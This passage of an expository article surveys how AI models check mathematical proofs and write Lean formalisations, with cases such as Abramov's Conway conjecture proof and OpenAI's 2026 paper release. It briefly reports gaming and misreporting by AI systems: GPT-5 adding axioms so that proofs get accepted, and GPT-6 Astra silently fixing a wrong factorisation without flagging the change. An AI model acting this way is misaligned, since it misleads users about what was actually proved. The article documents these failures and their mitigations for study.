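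When GPT-5.5 simply read an answer and listed the errors, it found 54% of them. Barkallah and colleagues then had it rewrite each proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model checked one block at a time, assuming that the results the block used were correct. This makes it easier to notice when a proof uses a stronger version of an earlier result, as in the {1, −2} example, because the original result is next to the argument that uses it. The method found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% after several.

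Repeating the plain check found almost no additional errors. If two runs had been independent and each had missed 46% of the errors, both would have missed about 21%, so together they would have found about 79%. The actual result of a second reading by GPT-5.5 was close to the bottom row of the table.

Errors were harder to find in whole papers. Barkallah and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Repeated runs helped more here, but after eight runs the model had still missed about 40% of the known errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have been real mistakes that the authors hadn't reported.

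The calculation does not account for false alarms. Roughly a quarter of GPT-5.5's objections to the First Proof answers did not match anything the referees had found. The user has to work out which objections are right, and an unnecessary repair can introduce a new flaw.

Idrissi usually has two or three other models look for faults in a promising argument before he reads it closely. This makes sense because most of the models Dekoninck and colleagues compared were worst at judging their own proofs. But he doesn't treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated. In the calculation's terms, a second model should leave him between 79% and 93%. Barkallah and colleagues tested one model at a time, so their results can't narrow that range.

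In First Proof, UCLA Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which use the same underlying model, made closely matching errors on the probability question. Both relied on the same two kinds of unsupported inequality, and referees found a counterexample to one of them. ProofCouncil mainly used that model too, but it also consulted Gemini and Claude, and its answer passed. A single case can't show that it passed because it consulted the other models.

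A software error can also make models appear to agree. In an experiment described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), three models checked an incorrect proof and the system recorded three rejections. Two of the models had found real flaws, but the third had returned an error message, which the software stored as a rejection.

The models' objections are therefore more useful than their approval. A user can often check a proposed counterexample in minutes, while "no errors found" gives the user nothing to check. Partway through their study, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving the human judges a list of possible problems from o4-mini, which they had instructed not to give a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate.

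Idrissi's own reading is probably the most valuable step, since a person is less likely to miss the same errors as the models. He accepts that a system might one day be more reliable than people on certain tasks, but he would keep auditing it because it could behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

Models can also check proofs written by people. On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo, who wrote it without AI, was trying to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original statement to a large family of similar problems.

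According to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), Masullo began the work as a graduate student at Stanford and continued for about 12 years. His adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft closely for months. Vakil and Conrad had planned to wait until enough experts had checked it, but Alpöge's announcement led Vakil to post it early.

About eight hours later, Vakil added a note, quoted by Torres, saying that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". 财联社, citing a summary by the mathematician John Baez, reports that a key calculation may be wrong and another inference fails. The draft also had only placeholder text in place of its conclusion, and the central theorem and its proof were missing.

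That was very fast. A person reading a page a minute would need almost 16 hours just to read 940 pages, and far longer to check them. But at least one problem, the placeholder, was obvious to anyone who turned to the right page. Masullo said he already knew that the draft contained many errors and had meant to spend about a year revising it. It is unclear how many errors the models missed, or how many false alarms the mathematicians discarded before they wrote to Vakil.

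Riehl's argument applies to Masullo's flawed draft, since Masullo can draw on 12 years of work in trying to repair it. Conrad said extensive revisions were under way. The models' objections showed where the draft needed work, but not whether Masullo's approach could be made to work.

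## Working in a loop with a proof assistant

A mathematician who asks a model to criticise a written proof has to separate real objections from false alarms, and still doesn't know how many errors the model missed. Lean checks every step, so many people have a model write the proof as Lean code and correct it until Lean accepts it. In 2026 a programmer with little mathematical training used this method to obtain a Lean proof of a 50-year-old conjecture by John Conway.

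### Compile, read the errors, correct

The user or the model first states the theorem in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The model replaces the placeholder with a draft and compiles the file, which makes Lean check the proof. If Lean reports errors, the model reads them, edits the code and compiles again.

For example, a model proving that "p and q" implies "q and p" might start with this:

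```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.left
  · sorry
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the claim into two goals, q and then p, which are statements that still need a proof. The draft uses `h.left` for the first goal, and Lean reports that this line proves p instead of q. The model changes `h.left` to `h.right`. Lean now accepts the file with a warning about `sorry`, and the model can have Lean display the remaining goal, p. The model replaces `sorry` with `exact h.left`, and no goals remain.

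A larger job involves many files and more kinds of action. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the software verification company Galois, lists what Claude Code might do when a user asks why a theorem seems unprovable. The agent writes a to-do list, finds the theorem, reads the surrounding code and compiles the file to confirm the error. Then it looks up the relevant definitions and documentation, proposes a repair, asks for permission to edit the file and compiles it again. The process can take several minutes.

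### What an error message tells the model

Lean's error message gives the exact line that failed, what that line proves and what it should have proved, whereas a referee might just call a step "unclear" and leave the author to guess what is missing. Lean applies the same standard to every line, however confident the surrounding text sounds, and misses no gap in the logic unless its kernel has a bug. By contrast, when GPT-5.5 simply read the First Proof answers, it missed nearly half of the known errors, and reading them again hardly helped.

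The Galois post suggests that this strictness helps explain why Claude Code is surprisingly good at Lean. People find it exhausting to justify every tiny step, but an agent gets detailed feedback whenever it fails to justify one. The post adds that tools for agents should perhaps be even stricter and report more about each failure than a person would want to read.

Lean's feedback is less helpful for working out why a proof failed. The theorem might be false, or the model might have chosen a bad strategy or left out a bracket. A referee can show that a theorem is false with a counterexample, while a model working only from Lean's errors could keep rewriting its proof. The Galois author ran into a theorem that was false because of the formalisation's data type. Fixing it required changing the type and rewriting many of the definitions and proofs, which Claude Code managed on its second attempt,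 under close supervision.

Lean can also accept a badly written proof. Arthur Paulino, a participant in the forum thread that West started in September 2025, pointed out that Lean might take ten minutes to check one proof of a theorem and two seconds to check another. Another participant, Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias, said that style matters a lot when people have to maintain a proof as the code around it changes, but not if they only need it once.

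*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with Lean code, and that three papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because if all three papers share one error, it could easily have occurred in papers without Lean by chance. A better argument is that a wrong sign in a Lean proof would normally stop it compiling. Buzzard still wants people to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because the theorem in the code may not be the one in the paper.

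### Which early failures remain

West's thread records how the loop worked in 2025. West used GPT-5 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and found that Claude and Gemini "failed spectacularly every time". A participant who formalised problems for Project Numina agreed, calling Claude Code "unable to do anything". Yet the Galois author produced 2,535 lines of Lean with Claude Code in the same year. The tasks and surrounding software differed, so these reports are a poor guide to which model was best.

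One early failure was that models acted on incomplete lists of errors. Lean can take a while to process a file, and a tool that collects the messages too soon misses some. The Project Numina contributor considered this the method's most important weakness, because GPT-5 couldn't tell whether the list was complete. The solution was to end the file with a `#check` command, which prints information about an expression. Its output shows that Lean has reached the end. An agent can also compile from the command line and wait for Lean to finish.

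Models also used to invent theorems that were not in Mathlib. Cursor skips certain folders when it searches a project, so West changed a setting to include the folder containing Mathlib. The Galois author installed an add-on that let Claude Code search the code, see the current goals and test snippets, and Claude's proofs became noticeably better. Such add-ons were still unreliable, and the Project Numina contributor gave up on a similar one because it had too many bugs.

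GPT-5's tendency to add an axiom to get a proof accepted is a more lasting problem, because the loop rewards any change that removes the errors. Users can prevent some cheating by restricting what the model may edit. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, lets its agents edit only marked parts of the file. Users can also list the axioms that the finished proof uses, and some projects publish this list. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a formalisation of a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge, lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

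There can be honest reasons to add an axiom. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), an agent edits a Lean proof to get a better upper bound on a mathematical constant. The researchers fixed the proof's structure in advance, so the agent can change the individual results but not how they depend on one another. Lean is slow at heavy numerical work, so they declared some numerical lemmas as axioms and supported them with certificates from Arb, a program that calculates with guaranteed limits on its errors. Anyone who relies on the final bound has to trust those certificates as well as Lean.

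The need for a supplied plan has changed the most. In 2025 the Project Numina contributor always supplied one, and GPT-5 still did best when the main difficulty was finding the right Mathlib results. By 2026 AlphaProof Nexus could start from only a formal statement and a placeholder, even on open Erdős problems. Formalisations of known proofs also grew much larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run of about eleven days in August 2026 in which Claude proved tens of thousands of intermediate theorems, too many for a person to have planned individually in that time.

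Mistakes that produce no error message are still hard to deal with. The Galois author used Claude Code to formalise a 2009 paper about concurrent programs, having co-written the paper but forgotten most of its details. Claude Code usually made slow progress and needed a few corrections per task. Fairly often it got stuck and kept trying similar fixes. In rare cases it got a concept wrong, wrote the error into the code comments, and relied on those comments in later rounds. The code still compiled, so the author had to notice the error and untangle everything Claude Code had built on it.

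Because of these rare mistakes, the author thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand, and it was only about half finished. More than half of the code was definitions. Lean had checked the theorems about them, but only someone who knew the subject could confirm that the definitions described the intended kind of program. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but Lean's error messages can't help them find the ones that remain.

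### Abramov's proof of Conway's refinement conjecture

Dan Abramov is a programmer known for his work on React, a tool for building websites. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) describes himself as a "math noob", but he had already used Lean. He had written an introduction to it for his blog, *The Math Is Haunted*, which starts with a proof that 2 equals 2. In July 2025, he had also asked on the Lean forum how much support there was for surreal numbers, the number system that Conway's conjecture is about (Abramov, 2025).

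Surreal numbers come from repeatedly putting a new number in every gap between the existing ones and at either end. The first step gives 0, the second adds −1 and 1, and the third adds −2, −1/2, 1/2 and 2. Continuing through infinitely many steps, and then further still, gives every ordinary number as well as infinite ones. The simplest infinite number is ω, which is larger than every ordinary whole number, and 1/ω is smaller than every positive fraction. Conway called the whole numbers of this system omnific integers. They include 3 and −5, but also ω, ω + 1 and even ω/2.

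The conjecture is that if ab = cd for omnific integers, the factors on one side can be split into pieces that recombine to give the factors on the other. More precisely, there are omnific integers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. This is easy for ordinary whole numbers. In 10 × 21 = 6 × 35, for example, the pieces are 2, 5, 3 and 7.

The property can fail in other number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). None of these four factors can be usefully broken up further, so there are no pieces to rearrange. For ordinary whole numbers, we can prove the property by splitting everything into primes, but ω has no such splitting because it equals 2 × ω/2, which equals 2 × 2 × ω/4, and so on forever. The property can still hold in specific cases. For example, the pieces for 2 × ω/2 = 3 × ω/3 are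 1, 2, 3 and ω/6. Conway conjectured that suitable pieces always exist.

Abramov chose the field because he found surreal numbers beautiful, but he let Claude choose the problem. He asked which open questions appealed to it most, told it to read more about them, and then asked it to pick one and "be bold". Claude chose Conway's conjecture because recent work by L'Innocente and Mantova had reduced it to whether every irreducible series of a certain kind with infinitely many terms is prime. An element is irreducible if it can be factored only in trivial ways. It is prime if it divides a product only when it divides at least one of the factors. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 2 is irreducible but not prime, because it divides 6, which is the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but divides neither factor.

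Claude also said the conjecture was the last of Conway's conjectures about his own numbers to remain open. Abramov says he still doesn't know whether that is true. He was persuaded because 2026 was the 50th anniversary of Conway's book *On Numbers and Games*, which contains the conjecture.

Before he started, Abramov asked whether the conjecture could be stated fairly briefly in Lean, because he thought he could never convince anyone to look at a proof otherwise. This was probably his most important decision, since he couldn't judge a written proof himself and had no reputation in mathematics to make experts read one. With a short formal statement, he could ask them to check only the statement, which is much less work, and have Lean check the proof.

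His first attempts failed badly. He asked Claude which papers it needed and converted them from PDF to TeX, the format mathematicians write papers in, so that it wouldn't have to decode the PDFs repeatedly. Then he simply told it to solve the problem. At Claude's suggestion, he also had it look for a counterexample, and he told it not to hesitate to use up all his tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage. If the proof he eventually obtained is correct, there was no counterexample to find. Lean can check a proposed counterexample, but it can't show in advance that a search for one will fail.

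The project took a month of Abramov's free time and what he calls a "boatload" of tokens. That is little time for a problem open for 50 years, but much more work than typing a single prompt. He answers "yes, and no, and yes" when he asks whether AI alone could do it.

The finished proof passed the mechanical checks of a public registry. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* takes a fixed version of a project's files, checks the proof with Lean, and publishes the exact statement along with the libraries it uses and any comments from reviewers. In Palomar's template, a short file contains the statement for people to read, and a second file connects it to the full proof. Kim Morrison had proposed much the same arrangement in 2025 for projects like Eric Vergo's.

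The statement that Abramov asks people to check is 12 lines long, though readers also need to know what its terms mean. A few people who know both Lean and the field told him the statement seemed correct. He concluded that the proof was probably right unless it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

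Abramov had to understand what omnific integers are, what the conjecture claims and what Lean does and doesn't check. He didn't need to understand the proof, so the word "vibed" in his title is accurate. He writes that the absurdity of solving a problem without understanding its substance was part of the appeal. With help from others, he also met West's condition that somebody must know exactly what the final theorem asserts. Vergo could have asked for the same help with his Chebyshev theorem, but Abramov had planned for it before Claude started on the proof.

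### Mathematicians who formalise their own papers

Unlike Abramov, Mitchell Taylor is a research mathematician with limited programming experience. He used Lean to check arguments he already understood. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in autumn 2025, and that he missed several lectures and perhaps some of the homework. Even so, about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check later that a model had formalised his papers correctly.

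Jaume de Dios Pont, Taylor's collaborator and the teacher of that course, suggested in February 2026 that they try formalising papers with language models. Within a month they had formalised two of their joint papers in Lean, although the code was very poor. Taylor says the quality has since improved dramatically, and more than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers. His post links to instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

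Taylor chooses how much to do himself according to what he wants from the result:

- **To check quickly that a theorem is correct,** he lets the model write the Lean code with little human input, which is autoformalisation.
- **To explore the overall structure of a proof or a field,** he guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. He calls this semi-autoformalisation.
- **To understand a theorem as deeply as possible,** he recommends that people lead the formalisation and write it to Mathlib's standard. They then have to find the best way to state the theorem, an efficient proof and code that others can reuse.

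Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is still in progress. In his field, partial differential equations, a paper of more than 100 pages typically has five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together. If each of six parts had a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all six were sound would be about 53%. Taylor and his collaborators therefore treat formally verified parts as "checkpoints", which let them take bigger risks in the rest of the work.

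This can produce enormous amounts of code. Taylor's collaborator Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March 2026, but by November he had produced several million lines. The whole of Mathlib has a little over two million. Another collaborator, David Muñoz-Lahoz, instead built a library that others in his field can reuse. It covers Banach lattices, a kind of space studied in analysis, and he had the core theory in place within two months.

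Formalising a paper can also improve the written proof. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, reports finding many errors and omissions in the number theory paper he was formalising, and corrects them in the Lean version. He used no language models, so the benefit came from formalising the proof in Lean. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes repairing and refining a proof about the Laver function through formalisation. The formalisers hoped their work would speed up the review of the original proof.

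An author who takes no part in the formalisation could miss this benefit. If a model fixes a gap in the paper's proof while writing the Lean code but doesn't report it, the gap remains in the paper. Taylor's method does not prevent this by itself, so authors who want a correct paper as well as a correct theorem need to ask the model what it had to change.

### Which decisions people keep

Abramov handed over almost everything except choosing the field, deciding to go ahead and looking for people to check the statement. Taylor hands over the code but often keeps the definitions. To find out what other people prefer, Collins, Frieder and colleagues surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, then watched seven people formalise proofs with and without AI (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026).

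Of the 27 people who gave a meaningful answer about the workflow they wanted, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalisation, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep creative or strategic control while working with AI, and another four never wanted to use it. Unreliability was the most common complaint, made by nearly three-quarters of the people who used the tools at least sometimes.

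In the experiment, all seven participants knew at least basic Lean and had taken a university mathematics course. Each received six problems with written proofs, ranging from simple number theory to topology, and had to translate both the statement and the proof into Lean. They did three problems without AI and three with any tools they liked. Collins and colleagues timed the work from screen recordings and counted an answer as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

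Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points, though with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50. Nobody solved one particular problem, with or without AI. AI had no clear effect on speed. People using it took an estimated seven minutes or so longer per problem, but the data were consistent with anything from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower.

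The recordings showed three ways of dividing the work:

| Participants | What they did themselves | What they gave to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Chose the direction and wrote most of the Lean | Autocompletion and searching for lemmas |
| One | Made occasional edits | Wrote most of the formalisation |
| One | Directed the work and stayed closely involved | Suggested lemmas, wrote routine code and restyled parts of the proof |

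Most participants therefore kept control of the strategy and did much of the detailed work themselves. One liked to write the initial function names and definitions personally, to keep control of the project's "shape and feel". Another gave easy lemmas to a specialised proving model and used other tools to suggest formal statements. Even wrong suggestions could lead the participant to useful definitions in the library.

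Participants regularly judged suggestions one at a time and rejected or deleted those that didn't fit. Six of the seven used more than one tool, partly to make up for the weaknesses of each. The person who relied on AI most had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics and solved only one problem. Inexperience, weak tools or relying so heavily on AI could explain this, but one person's results aren't enough to tell which.

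Collins and colleagues finished the experiment before agents such as Claude Code became popular. Their participants had to carry code and errors between tools by hand, which gave them many chances to inspect both. An agent now does this itself, so a user who wants the same control has to decide when to stop the agent and inspect its work. The participants, like Taylor but unlike Abramov, also started with a correct written proof, so the experiment can't show how much control people would keep, or how well they would do, when nobody yet knows a proof.

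## Whether the formal statement matches the written claim

Abramov asked experts to read only the 12 lines of Lean that state Conway's conjecture, because Lean could check everything else. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means the same as the sentence in a paper. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to judge that. In late 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs faster than people were reading the statements.

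### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard explained on his blog, Xena, how readers should treat the claim that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean. He thinks Lean code is important evidence, but he wants people to ask four questions about a repository before accepting that claim, particularly if an AI system wrote the code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and the second is whether the code compiles. The other two apply to code that does compile, because AI systems sometimes cheat and Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness.

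It is easy to overlook whether the formal statement matches the written claim because mathematicians use "theorem" for both a statement and its proof, which Lean keeps separate. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns newcomers that they can write "2 + 2 = 5" in Lean and name it without proving anything. They can also name some complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis.

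### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Slightly rearranged, Buzzard's example of an attempt to state it in Lean is:

```
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The last line reads "for every natural number n, if n is at least 3, then for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". Lean compiles this without complaint. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. To repair it, the author has to say that a, b and c are positive:

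```
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Anyone who tried to prove the first version would discover this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempt. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the fact that every prime greater than 2 is odd, which in Lean is `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`. If a model wrote `p < 2` by mistake, Lean would accept a very short proof, because there are no primes below 2. The lecture calls such a statement, which applies to no numbers, vacuous. A model could also add an assumption, such as p being less than 100, and prove a narrower theorem than the author claimed.

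Lean's own conventions can also hide a mismatch from readers who don't know them. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives, in essence, this example. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r be 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works, so r doesn't exist either. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, n is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

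Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can detect every case of this kind, even with the help of a machine that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. But their proof concerns the worst possible inputs. It rules out a translator that never fails, but it doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate, since their authors normally prove that the objects they define exist.

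### Short statements with long definitions

Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the missing condition in Buzzard's example. Other statements take much longer to check because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions they need.

The Hodge conjecture is one of these. In November someone submitted a formal statement of it to Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind repository. According to Xena, the statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. One of the definitions missing from Mathlib was the cycle class map, which relates shapes defined by polynomial equations to the topology of the space that contains them.

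Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all as a few infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof in 2026. The formal statement is only a few lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines matter for the statement because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

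In his view, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If the code for one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it covers groups that belong elsewhere on the list, because the statement would still be true, and perhaps much easier to prove.

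The argument also depends on the fact that mathematicians already knew the right list. With a conjecture, a formal proof could mean either that someone has settled the question or that the formal statement is easier than the conjecture itself. The definitions behind the Hodge conjecture therefore need closer reading than those behind the classification.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of papers, many of them with Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the papers came from an internal model. The same unreleased model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier.

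Accounts of the release give several totals, which count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Papers |
| 372 | Families of results, each on one problem |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code, by Buzzard's count in November |
| About 38 | Of those 290, the ones whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem |
| 3 | Papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day |

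There are nearly twice as many papers as families because the model often wrote more than one paper on a problem. In theoretical computer science, for example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families containing 73 papers. Some later accounts give 377 results instead of 372. OpenAI kept updating the repository after the release, which may explain the difference.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The two exceptions were a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which a person edited for readability. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues note that only those ten have prompts. For the rest, readers have to judge the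 finished paper without knowing what the model tried.

OpenAI reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of all the problems it attempted. The 6% rate is low because OpenAI chose major open problems, and a mathematician with a more modest question might get much better results.

The zeta function result is the easiest of the major results to check. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses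 Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for it to differ from the written claim. The paper is 199 pages long, but a number theorist who reads Lean could check the formal statement in a few minutes.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. This shows how errors spread when a model builds on its own unchecked work. The release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate the paper's proof even if its own argument is sound.

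OpenAI had warned readers about this. The repository's introduction, which *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes, says that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### When the code proves a smaller theorem

Xena reports that around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem of the paper, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete and included whatever it had.

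Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Multiplicity measures how badly behaved a geometric shape is at a point, and the conjecture says that this number cannot go down in moving to a certain kind of larger algebraic system. The paper claims a proof with no restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes the code for the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

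The published percentages don't measure whether the formal statement matches the written claim. Buzzard says that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues say that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. A complete certificate has no missing steps, but it may prove a lesser theorem than the one the paper claims. If each of Buzzard's 290 theorems belongs to a different paper, about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, have code that at least states the main theorem.

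Even for those, someone has to compare the two statements. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later Buzzard wrote that, for many of the papers, some of his questions were still unanswered, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

Partial formalisation can be reasonable. In the forum discussion that Buzzard started in 2025, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, imagined papers in which authors formalise one intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the traditional way. Emily Riehl similarly suggested formalising the most delicate arguments so that the written version could concentrate on the broader ideas. A formal proof of Corollary 5.4 fits this description well, as long as the paper states that only the corollary was formalised. If the paper is labelled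 only "Lean", readers have to find out for themselves which part the formal proof covers.

Using other models to check that formal statements match the written ones hasn't been reliable so far. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, it relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious faults. Meta had said that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. In the material on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib. The reviewers looked at particular books, so their comments don't give an error rate for all 26.

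### A valid formal proof beside a different written one

If the formal statement matches the paper's theorem and Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem is true, but the written proof might still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that result could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

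The model can also replace a correct written proof with a different correct one, so Lean never checks the written proof. In another test, the theorem was that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square grid of numbers that is unchanged when its rows and columns swap places), the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal of A become zero. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the symmetry directly. For a 2 by 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is a² + 2b² + c², which cannot be negative.

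The Lean code can differ from the written argument because the loop ends as soon as Lean accepts the code, and no step compares the two. If the written argument has an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Le Duc and Liberti made much the same point about their own system.

Even if the Lean proof is translated back into ordinary language, someone would still have to confirm that the new text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original paper. An author could avoid the second check by publishing the new text in place of the original.

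### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript, which is 166 pages long according to *From Solvers to Research*, is a much larger example. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with its Lean code and described two places where the text and the code differ.

One is a lemma about functions on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). Given a function F, the lemma finds a second function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F, and bounds the second function's derivatives. To bound the first m of them, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5.

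Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. Solving the equation can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, while each extra derivative of F that the proof controls shrinks the wave's contribution by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/k³, which is fast enough in two dimensions for the total to be finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that requires them to shrink like 1/k⁴, so it needs a fifth.

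The Lean version here is weaker than the paper's. This evidently didn't affect the main theorem, since Lean accepted the complete proof and F has derivatives of every order. But a researcher who wanted to reuse the four-derivative bound couldn't cite the Lean code as proof of it.

The other difference affects the method as well as the bound. At one stage OpenAI has to show that two solutions of the equations are the same, which requires a bound on the effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean version also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place.

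The extra dependence arises because the Lean proof avoids a published result that the paper cites about operators called Riesz transforms. It instead uses a simpler fact about these operators and a Sobolev inequality, which limits a function's size in terms of its derivatives. The model presumably did this because it would otherwise have had to prove the published result in Lean too. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, not just "almost every" moment as in the paper, so it is hard to say which bound is better.

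Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they call these differences mistranslations, which seems a little harsh. OpenAI describes its code as formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean just the main theorems, and people who formalise proofs by hand also change lemmas to suit the library. But they are right that the paper still needs the same refereeing as any other, because the Lean code verifies the main theorem but not the written lemmas and arguments that mathematicians would read and reuse.

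Finding such differences may not take long. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. They had named the passage in each prompt and said they were worried about it, so this was easier than finding a mismatch somewhere in 166 pages. Confirming the answers by hand was slow and delicate. Still, an author could ask a model to compare every lemma in a paper with its Lean counterpart and publish the list of differences, so that referees know where Lean's check doesn't apply.

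### Morrison's two files

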